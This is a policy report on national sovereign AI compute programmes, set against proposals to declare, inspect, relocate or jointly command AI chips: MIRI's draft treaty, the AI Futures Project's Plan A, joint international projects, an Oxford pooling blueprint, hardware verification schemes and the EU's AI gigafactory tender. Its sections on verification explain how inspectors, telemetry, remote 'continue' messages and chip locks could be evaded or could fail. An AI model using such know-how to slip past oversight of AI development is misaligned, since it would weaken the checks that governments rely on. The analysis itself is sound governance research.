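# National AI computing programmes and the resistance to hosting compute abroad or in shared international sites

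## What sovereign compute means and how much of it there is

Sovereign compute is AI computing capacity that a state wants located on its own territory and under its own law and control. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and electric power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Governments in Europe, India, the Gulf and elsewhere now pay for such capacity, largely because they do not want to depend on foreign companies for a technology that they expect their economies and armed forces to need. Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI have proposed international agreements under which states would report their chips, let foreigners inspect them, move them to shared international sites or share control over them. Such agreements look hard to reconcile with sovereign compute, though how hard depends on what a government means by "sovereign" and how much compute it has.

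### Why compute can be counted

An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous volume of simple arithmetic that AI systems need. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and operators connect thousands of them together. In *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a small cluster of 1,024 chips needs between 1.6 and 2.4 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads. An inspector could overlook a site of that size among ordinary data centres, but a site of several hundred megawatts, with its own substation or gas turbines, would be harder to miss. The world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,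 Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026.

AI chips can also be counted from records, because so few companies make them. *AI chip sales*, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that account for the large majority of world capacity. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch can therefore estimate the world's stock from company accounts, analysts' reports and customs records without finding every data centre. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), contrasts chips with data, whose location and ownership are much harder to track.

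Chips differ in speed, so analysts need a common unit. They use the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it by a simple calculation:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ those of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit is crude because it is based only on operations. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that memory and software also affect how useful a chip is. The unit also doesn't reflect whether the chips are in use.

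### Five meanings of "sovereign"

Imagine that an Emirati investment fund owns a data centre building outside Casablanca and the chips inside, which an American company supplied. A French cloud company operates the centre, meaning its staff decide which jobs run and who gets an account. Suppose also that the French company is a subsidiary of a Japanese group, and that Japanese courts can order the group to produce records its subsidiaries hold abroad.

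| Question | Country | What that country's government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the chips sit? | Morocco | Tax, regulate and inspect the site; in an emergency, seize it |
| Who owns them? | United Arab Emirates | Press the fund to sell or withdraw them |
| Who operates them? | France | Give orders to the company that runs the machines |
| Who supplies them? | United States | Refuse licences for replacement chips |
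| Whose law reaches them, besides the law of the countries above? | Japan | Demand records through the operator's parent company |

Morocco's prime minister could open this data centre as a sovereign one, and in one sense of the word that would be true.

The last row depends on two kinds of jurisdiction. A state can claim authority over people, things and acts inside its borders, including foreign ones (territorial jurisdiction), and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act (nationality jurisdiction). Morocco has a territorial claim over everything on the site, while France, Japan and the Emirates have nationality claims over their firms involved in it. These claims would conflict if, for example, a Japanese court demanded the site's records and Moroccan law forbade their export, because the operator would have to break one country's law. A law is extraterritorial when a state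 applies it to its companies' conduct or data in other countries.

Export controls extend the reach of a supplier's home law even further, because the conditions attach to the goods themselves. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes a US rule of late 2026 that requires licences for AI chips headed to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and caps the compute that Chinese firms may rent.

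*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes requiring data to stay in the country from controlling it, since foreign companies can still manage what is stored on local machines. It treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance, formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and to act on it. A government that owns a data centre can have legal sovereignty but lack operational sovereignty if none of its own people know how to run it.

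The mismatch between owning and hosting extends across the AI industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions it records, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its firms and four located on its territory. Liu and Turobov say that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of production establishes government control by itself.

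A government finds it easier to regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has invested in its territory than with one that sells to it from abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede, however, that a data centre built by Microsoft in Kenya would be largely foreign-operated and would depend on foreign hardware and regular updates from the provider.

### What an agreement might ask

An international agreement on AI could require a state to declare its compute, let outsiders monitor it, relocate it, or share command over it. These demands are listed roughly from least to most intrusive.

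Declaring compute means reporting where it is and what it consists of. For example, if Morocco told an international body that a site near Casablanca holds 10,000 H100 chips and draws about 20 megawatts, the site would be a declared facility.

Monitoring lets outsiders check the report. Inspectors might count the racks twice a year, and a sealed meter might send them hourly readings of the site's power draw. The meter is a simple form of telemetry, the automatic records of what a facility's machines are doing.

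Relocation moves the hardware: the 10,000 chips go into crates and come out in a data centre in Norway.

Sharing command of computing hardware gives other states a say in how it is used. For instance, officials from Morocco and two other countries might each have to approve any training run above an agreed size before it starts.

The demands affect different meanings of "sovereign". Neither a declaration nor monitoring changes any of the five answers in the table, though monitoring shows foreigners part of what the operator sees, which a military user may find intolerable. Relocation changes where the chips sit and therefore whose territorial law applies. Shared command reduces the operator's authority, even if no chips move. The ranking of these demands by intrusiveness is therefore only approximate. A government that cares mostly about territory might accept foreign officials with a veto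 at home but refuse to ship anything abroad, while one that cares mostly about command might do the opposite.

This report also distinguishes three arrangements for siting compute. Hosting abroad means keeping a state's compute on another state's territory, whoever owns it. Morocco's chips in Norway would be hosted abroad even if Morocco alone decided how to use them. A neutral host is a state outside the main rivalry that houses other states' compute, as Switzerland would be if the United States and China both placed chips there. A shared site is a data centre governed jointly by several states or by an international body. It could be in a neutral country or in Texas, because the term refers to who governs the site. Moving a data centre to another country therefore does not by itself make it shared.

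### How much there is, and where

In a May 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Josh You estimated the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and it has grown since. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024.

The most familiar figures for national shares of compute come from a count of clusters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, 14 per cent in China and less than 5 per cent in the European Union. Epoch AI, whose dataset covers the same month, gives China 15 per cent. However, the data site *US vs China* estimates that this dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world cluster performance, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat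 its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises newer estimates, which count chips rather than clusters, from customs and production data published in October 2026. It reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for everybody else. The American share also seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, gives the United States 60 to 63 per cent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. If those figures are right, the cluster count probably overstated the American share in May 2025, but the share has since risen to about the level it gave.

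Eighteen per cent of the May 2026 total would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, and few countries have any of it. Bug.hr's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian report on research at Oxford University, says that only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI, and only 24 have compute relevant to training advanced models. Europe has less compute than its wealth would suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one site Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. They know of no major operational concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

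These are all shares by location, and shares by ownership differ. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American cloud companies commonly build abroad, so some of the 18 per cent must be American-owned compute in other countries. Shares by use would differ again, because customers can rent a cluster from another continent, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes.

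China has about 6 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents if one counts only the chips its companies legally own, and about 14 per cent if one counts all those they can use. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch estimate reported in the chip newsletter *Weekly*. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch puts at about 660,000 more, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk adds what Chinese firms rent abroad and arrives at about 2.8 million, but says it would be shocked if that figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

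The Carnegie paper gives reasons to doubt that national programmes can close the gap. In its financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, speed matters more than electricity prices or taxes. A one-year delay costs an American project about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, compared with 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The paper describes these estimates as highly uncertain, and the Emirati one does not account for the war with Iran. Construction had not begun on the AI gigafactories, the European Union's flagship scheme, more than a year after they were announced.

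Syed and colleagues count over $200 billion in state-led commitments across the Global South between 2024 and 2026, though they warn that spending data for such projects are often incomplete or promotional. By comparison, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026 alone, according to Carnegie. With spending this uneven, a government can multiply its own capacity while its share of the world's total still shrinks.

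### Chips or consent

Phillips-Robins and colleagues nevertheless think that a small share of compute can give a country or bloc leverage, as a small share of oil can. They suggest that even a single-digit percentage of world supply would let it do real harm to others, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

The comparison looks too generous. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and at that pace new chips would replace a lost 5 per cent in a little over two weeks. A sudden outage would still hurt the customers who had booked those machines, but it would be a weak long-term threat. The government would also need the power to switch the machines off, but the operator may hold that power and the owner's home state may contest it.

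A state can also gain leverage by refusing consent, however few chips it hosts, because foreign inspectors need its permission to enter its territory. A state that stays outside an agreement can also host compute for those trying to avoid it. Southeast Asia shows how quickly this can happen. The former US official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, relative to the size of their economies, by absorbing demand that had previously gone to China. Epoch has found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled to China through Malaysia.

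The questions for each national programme are whether capacity this small can constrain an international agreement at all and, if so, whether the constraint comes from the chips themselves or from needing the consent of the government that paid for them.

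## Proposals for internationally monitored or shared AI compute

Proposed agreements vary widely in what they would require governments to accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the race to build AI smarter than people, proposes leaving large data centres where they are, sending in inspectors and banning big training runs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China each to give the other the means to destroy its data centres. Others propose that many countries build advanced AI together in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. A group at Oxford University wants countries other than the United States and China to pool their compute so that they depend on neither.

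### MIRI's limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues believe nobody knows how to build it safely, and they want governments to prevent it until somebody does, which may take decades. A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts the same idea into treaty language and accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

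Both versions limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Anyone could carry out a run of fewer than 10²² FLOP without approval. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and the agreement would ban anything larger. The ban would have covered several good models of 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty text sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model.

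Limits on training are worth little if people can train in secret, so the drafters also had to decide how small a cluster to worry about. They settled on 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to sit in a declared facility. The commentary on this rule at If Anyone Builds It justifies the number by how long 16 chips would take to reach each threshold:

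training time = operations in the run ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved)

An H100 can perform just under 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. If each chip achieves half of that in practice, 16 hidden chips would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold above which a run needs approval. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which runs are forbidden. At the same utilisation, the 10,000 chips at the hypothetical site near Casablanca would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

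This margin shrinks if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They therefore also want to restrict research on better training methods, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

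The agreement would impose few requirements on location, and a state could meet them without moving any chips abroad. Each state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities within its own jurisdiction. Inspectors might need to be able to reach these facilities within 12 hours from an international airport. The owner of a large data centre could keep it and leave it in place. A university with 40 chips in a basement might have to move them into a bigger data centre and use them over the network, as cloud customers already do. The inspecting agency could also tell a country with too many sites to merge some of them.

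Inspectors would also depend most on the host government when looking for small clusters. According to the commentary, intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents on their own, but it is uncertain whether they could find sites of 1,000, and anything below 100 may be quite hard to find. To find those, the agency would need domestic authorities to demand reports from owners, go through sales records and question technicians. A government that signed the agreement reluctantly could do this badly without openly refusing.

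The treaty text is much stricter about who controls the computing. A national programme that wanted to train a model between the two thresholds would first have to send its training code to a new International Superintelligence Agency and give the agency's staff supervised access to its data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the programme could begin training, but the agency could extend that period any number of times. It could also request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Foreign officials could therefore stop a training run on chips that the national government owns, houses and operates.

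In the treaty text, these officials answer to a council of 15 states, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council starts with only the United States and China, which may admit others. India or Germany could win a two-year seat on the larger council but would have to wait for an invitation to the smaller one. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because fewer members can change the rules faster. This is an advantage when the technology moves so quickly, but many governments are buying sovereign compute because they do not want the United States or China to decide what they may do with AI.

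Under either version, a sovereign data centre could keep running existing models for hospitals, schools or tax offices. Its operators could adapt a foreign model to a local language, within the limit on further training, but could not train a new national model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. A government that wants secure access to AI would therefore lose fairly little, but one that wants its own frontier model could not use its chips for the main purpose it bought so many for, even though it would keep them.

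A government could refuse to join, but the drafters have tried to deter this. Under the treaty text, only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on non-members, then sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of their AI projects. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as "excludable", meaning that suppliers can withhold it, unlike data and algorithms. This weakens the bargaining power of a holdout with a small national programme, because it can keep inspectors away from the chips it has but needs the coalition's permission to buy more.

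Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages. They also concede that the agreement could fail because of covert projects in member states or countries that stay outside it.

### Plan A and where its data centres would stand

The AI Futures Project accepts more AI development than MIRI does. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) presented its *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, companies publish all their AI research, dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

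Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the two governments would check on each other. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design and make them. Next they would trace existing chips from power use and customer records, and the planners expect to find 98.5 per cent. These chips would then go into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could visit and where monitoring equipment would record what the machines do. The planners think the equipment would take one or two years to develop. They also calculate that a country would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage with the missing 1.5 per cent, and argue from this that the deal should achieve its aims within a decade or two.

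Accounts of the plan differ on where these data centres would be. Astral Codex Ten describes a move into licensed sites but does not mention a move abroad, and says countries that join later would receive data centres on their own territory. In Forethought's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, whose author gave feedback on a draft of the plan, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada.

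These accounts are compatible, since a licensed site can be anywhere, but Forethought's fits better with the threat used to enforce the deal, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Moving data centres abroad makes that threat credible but adds little to monitoring. Chinese auditors could inspect a data centre in Nevada as easily as one in Mongolia. If they caught the Americans cheating, however, China could not destroy the Nevada site without attacking the United States. In Mongolia, the American machines would be within China's reach and outside American territory. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government.

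The arrangement is an unusual form of hosting abroad because each host is the rival's neighbour. Mongolia and Canada would presumably want a lot in return for housing some of the world's most valuable machines on the understanding that a neighbouring power might bomb them at short notice. Canada would also have to consider how far it could refuse a request from Washington.

In the scenario, other countries gain a larger share of the world's compute but little say in how it is governed. Forethought reports that by 2040 the United States has 35 per cent, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent, up from roughly 18 per cent now. Astral Codex Ten describes these other countries as observers who follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but who do not really vote and whose participation is not strictly necessary. A national programme would therefore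 gain machines on its own soil but lose control over how it used them. Europe might also lose control over where its data centres stood if it caught up with the leaders. Forethought supposes that some would then have to be within American striking distance and others within Chinese, so the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones it could not reach.

Forethought's main objection is that the plan would make a later breakdown more dangerous. Under the plan, software progress stops around 2030, but compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If the plan broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the added compute, and if it broke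 down in 2040, about 600 times faster. A process that would have lasted a year could be over in two weeks in the first case and a day in the second. Inspectors would have to notice a violation, and a government would have to act on it, within that time.

The government might also decide not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to fire first and suffer retaliation. Forethought points out that the same logic would protect a country that cheats on Plan A. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own and end up relatively weaker, because both countries would keep some chips in storage, out of each other's reach, in proportion to what they had before the deal. China would fall from more than half of America's compute to about a tenth. Forethought suggests that the two countries might hand the decision to bomb to highly reliable AI systems. I doubt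 that hosts would find this reassuring, and neither government has much reason to like it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for detailing how each country could cripple the other without providing a procedure for settling disputes before it comes to that. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents threaten each other by phone until Xi Jinping gives way. The essay argues that governments sign agreements largely to avoid such bargaining, and would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without rules for handling disagreements. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought that even a loose arrangement with open research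 would improve on the present race.

The same essay doubts that China would feel the need for such a deal. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The plan's author conceded that China would have much less reason to take part if it caught up, or if it did not believe that a short lead could be fatal. He or she added that a narrower gap would give the Americans more reason to want a deal. That reply has some force, but it also implies that the two countries may never want the deal at the same time.

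An American president might not be able to deliver on a plan to ship most of Amazon's and Microsoft's chips to Mongolia. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that private companies own the data centres, Congress controls legislation and money, and courts rule on property claims. The plan would involve all three. American analysts already worry about much milder forms of hosting abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of such sites as a strategic choice and warns of dependencies that may be costly or impossible to reverse.

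Critics and defenders also disagree about how intrusive the monitoring would be. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists duties familiar from many industries: chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The critical essay argues that taps on the optical cables inside data centres would let governments read most of what people ask AI systems, and that the plan guarantees privacy for only a small part of the world's compute. The plan's author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. A ministry that bought sovereign compute to keep its files from foreign governments would want this privacy question settled before signing.

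### One project for many countries

Rivals that find it too hard to monitor each other's data centres could build one together. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposed in 2024 that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian AI project, possibly spread over several sites. Inspection would be simpler because every member would have people inside, but the project would be harder to govern because the members would have to agree on what to build, who may use it and when to stop.

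CERN gives each member state one vote, which works for particle physics because no member expects to gain a military or commercial advantage from the results. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), look to Intelsat instead because they expect advanced AI to be mainly a commercial technology. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran a shared system of communications satellites, and its members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States started with about 61 per cent of the votes but needed some support from other members on important matters. It seems more likely to accept an AI project with these rules than one that gives it the same vote as Portugal. A smaller country would have a minority vote in a large project rather than full control of a small one.

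The choice of site would matter more for a shared AI facility than it did for CERN, because whoever controls the territory can cut the power, close the road or send in soldiers, regardless of the voting rules. CERN's founders considered sites in Denmark, France and the Netherlands before they chose Geneva, where voters in the canton then had to approve the laboratory in a referendum. The countries that were passed over still got full access to the science, but those passed over as host of the world's most capable AI system would have to trust the host not to seize it. Members could split the chips among several countries so that no host held enough to run the system alone, though this would make training slower and security more complicated. They could also choose a neutral host, but a small neutral state could not defend the site against a large member.

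Supporters of a joint project need to be clear about whether it would restrict national programmes. If it simply adds a large new data centre, each member contributes money, people or chips and keeps whatever else it has. If it is meant to prevent a race, members must also stop training comparable systems at home, and checking that they do requires declarations and inspections of national data centres as well as the joint one. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, combines an American-led project among allies with controls on who may import advanced chips. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored joint project as one of the conditions for lifting their proposed halt.

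### Pooling compute to gain independence

The proposals so far treat national control as something that states give up for the sake of safety. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead proposes that governments share command with partners to get more control over their AI than they have now. It addresses "AI bridge powers", countries outside the two leading ones that could build competitive models if they worked together. A country such as the Netherlands cannot afford a frontier programme of its own, but it can join a pool in which it has a vote rather than rent from American companies without one.

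According to the blueprint, these countries probably have enough existing, planned and reachable compute to produce frontier models within the next few years, but keeping up will probably take significantly more investment. Some of the 18 per cent of world compute outside the United States and China belongs to American cloud companies, which would not hand it over to a project meant to replace them, and the rest is scattered. The members would therefore have to either train models across distant data centres, which is harder than training in one place, or agree on where to build a big new one.

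The blueprint also gives an optimistic view of recruitment. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries outside the United States and China, and suggests that an inspiring project could draw many of them home. The 87 would include a Canadian who has spent ten years at a company in San Francisco. Whether she would return depends on salaries and on how much compute she would have, and the pool would be short of compute at first.

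Still, this pooling proposal requires the least from a national programme. The partners would need to tell each other what compute they have and agree on how to use it. Chips could stay in national data centres, and no rival would send inspectors. Without such inspections, the pool would do nothing by itself to restrain dangerous AI, and it would create another competitor at the frontier. But it might make a later agreement easier to negotiate, because the United States and China would be dealing with one partner that has substantial compute instead of thirty governments that have very little.

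### Keeping AI chips apart from military machines

Whichever agreement states choose, inspectors will be least welcome at data centres that also do military work. If a defence ministry kept its servers in the same hall as a civilian AI cluster, hourly readings of the hall's power use would show foreign officials when the ministry was unusually busy. A device on the network cables might record some of the ministry's traffic. The ministry would insist on weaker monitoring, and the other side would suspect it of using the military label to hide a training run.

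MIRI's treaty text asks states to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computer hardware, except for equipment the chips need. The commentary says mixed sites could make it harder to verify what the chips are doing, but it does not treat separation as essential, because mixed sites are common and separating them may not be worth it. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It would also let inspectors adapt their methods to a site's national security sensitivity, and would limit inspectors, where possible, to the information they need.

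Even with separation, other states would still want to know that the military building does not contain 5,000 AI chips, which takes at least some evidence about its power supply or a rare visit under strict rules. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a general trade-off between assurance and secrecy, because measures that give more assurance may also expose valuable secrets. Its example is the failed 1963 negotiation over how many inspections a year a full nuclear test ban required. Governments save money by funding a single national data centre for ministries, companies and the armed forces, but that data centre may be much harder to open to inspectors.

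### Which proposals need relocation

| Proposal | Declare | Be monitored | Relocate | Share command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | By an international agency | Small clusters, within the country | Approval of medium training runs; a ban on large ones |
| Plan A | All chips that governments can trace | By the rival's auditors | Into licensed sites; in Forethought's account, abroad | Joint limits on capability; the rival can stop the chips |
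| Joint project | At least the chips in the project | By the other members | Only if the project uses one site | Yes, by vote |
| Oxford blueprint | To partners | By partners, if at all | Not necessarily | Among partners |

Only Plan A, as Forethought describes it, requires countries to send most of their chips abroad. MIRI would prefer to avoid moving chips even within a country. Its proposal says that centralisation may be unnecessary if chips can be monitored in other ways, but that today's chips have too few security features for this.

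Future chips might have built-in mechanisms for monitoring and control, such as a signed record of the work they have done or a lock that keeps them out of large clusters without a licence. The commentary at If Anyone Builds It relies on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that mechanisms secure enough to resist a competent state that feared being caught would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take months. The commentary found little progress in the year after that study. Once a design exists, replacing old chips with new ones would take perhaps four years, though the commentary expresses hope that engineers could refit existing chips in one or two.

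Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still matter, even if they soon make up a tiny share of the world's fast-growing capacity, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A million of them can train the same model however many others exist. Scher and colleagues also doubt that remote reports are worth much if inspectors do not know where a chip is, since its owner could decline to update its software. Remote monitoring could thus replace relocation, but states would still have to declare their chips and allow occasional inspections.

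*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, found that many ideal verification methods were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often take their place. A government therefore has to choose between admitting foreign inspectors now and accepting foreign monitoring devices later. If it objects strongly to inspectors, it has a reason to pay for the devices. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that a US government centre and industry jointly lead a consortium to build and deploy them.

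*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that could work within a few years of serious effort. States would install verification hardware in their data centres and build one more data centre that all sides had verified. In a scheme of this type, the hardware could keep sealed records of what the chips did, and the trusted data centre could repeat a random sample of the work and report only whether the results matched. A state could then check its rival's claims without seeing the rival's models. Only the trusted data centre would need a location that all sides accepted, and it could be far smaller than the data centres it checked.

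None of these proposals is ready to implement. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the centres to restart. A shutdown may be worse for a national programme than moving its chips abroad, because chips in Norway can still run some of their owner's work.

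Remote control would do less to change Plan A. If "continue" messages worked perfectly, each country could stop the other's chips anywhere, and the United States could keep its data centres at home. Plan A calls for the machines to be within striking distance in case someone disables the remote control. That requirement could be dropped only if both governments trusted the control to hold against an owner who had the chips, the engineers and a strong reason to break it.

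## The European Union's AI gigafactories

The European Union has written its conditions for sovereign compute into a tender, so the four demands can be checked against a legal text. The Union uses the term "AI gigafactory" for a planned data centre with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, and it hopes to have up to seven. Private consortia would build and run them. Governments would commit in advance to buying computing time, and in return the consortia would have to keep the machines on EU territory, under EU law and largely under European control.

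### From 77 proposals to an open tender

The European Commission, the Union's executive, announced the plan in February 2025. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, an informal call for expressions of interest drew 77 proposals, with possible sites in Germany, Italy, France, Poland, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Portugal and Spain.

Turning that interest into bids has taken longer than the Commission planned. The formal tender was first due at the end of 2025, according to the Portuguese news site ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). In January 2026 the member governments amended the rules of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the Union and participating states jointly buy supercomputers, so that it could support gigafactories. EuroHPC JU opened the tender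 on 30 July, with bids due on 12 November.

EuroHPC JU has since extended both parts of the tender. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says bids for medium-sized sites (Lot 1) are now due on 4 February 2027, because some states need more time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money. On 25 November 2026, EuroHPC JU also moved the deadline for large sites (Lot 2) from 3 December to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* says the bidders needed time to prepare. ECO reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the first delay very regrettable but said that projects worth billions require several countries and companies to work together.

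The set of bids is not yet settled. EuroHPC JU discarded everything in its submission system, including finished bids, when it changed the deadlines in early November, and it asked bidders to file again. Several prospective bidders have announced themselves. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists a Spanish consortium led by Telefónica, a group called AION that includes the French operators Orange and Iliad, and a Nordic and Baltic group around Telia and Nokia. Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid but remained wary of the economics.

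The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and expects construction to begin that year. A consortium has up to 18 months from signing its contract to start operating. If consortia sign in mid-2027, the first machines could enter service as late as the end of 2028, almost four years after the announcement.

### The chips and the money

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide each project into two phases. A consortium first builds a smaller data centre, then expands it to full scale.

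| | Each medium project (Lot 1) | Each large project (Lot 2) | All seven projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU contribution, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU contribution, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |

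This would be a big increase for Europe. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that EuroHPC JU uses as its benchmark, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. But the 220,000 planned for the first phase are only about 1.1 per cent of the 20 million that existed worldwide in May 2026, and the full 600,000 are 3 per cent. The machines may also not run until the end of 2028. Even if world capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year until then, it will be about ten times larger, and the first phase will be roughly 0.1 per cent of it.

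The power requirements suggest that consortia will exceed these minimums. EuroHPC JU expects 25,000 H100-equivalents to need 15 to 30 megawatts, or 0.6 to 1.2 kilowatts each. A full-scale medium site must have at least 120 megawatts unless the bidder can justify less. At the same efficiency, that would power 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the required 75,000. There is no upper limit on chips, though a larger site gets no EU money beyond the maximum for its lot.

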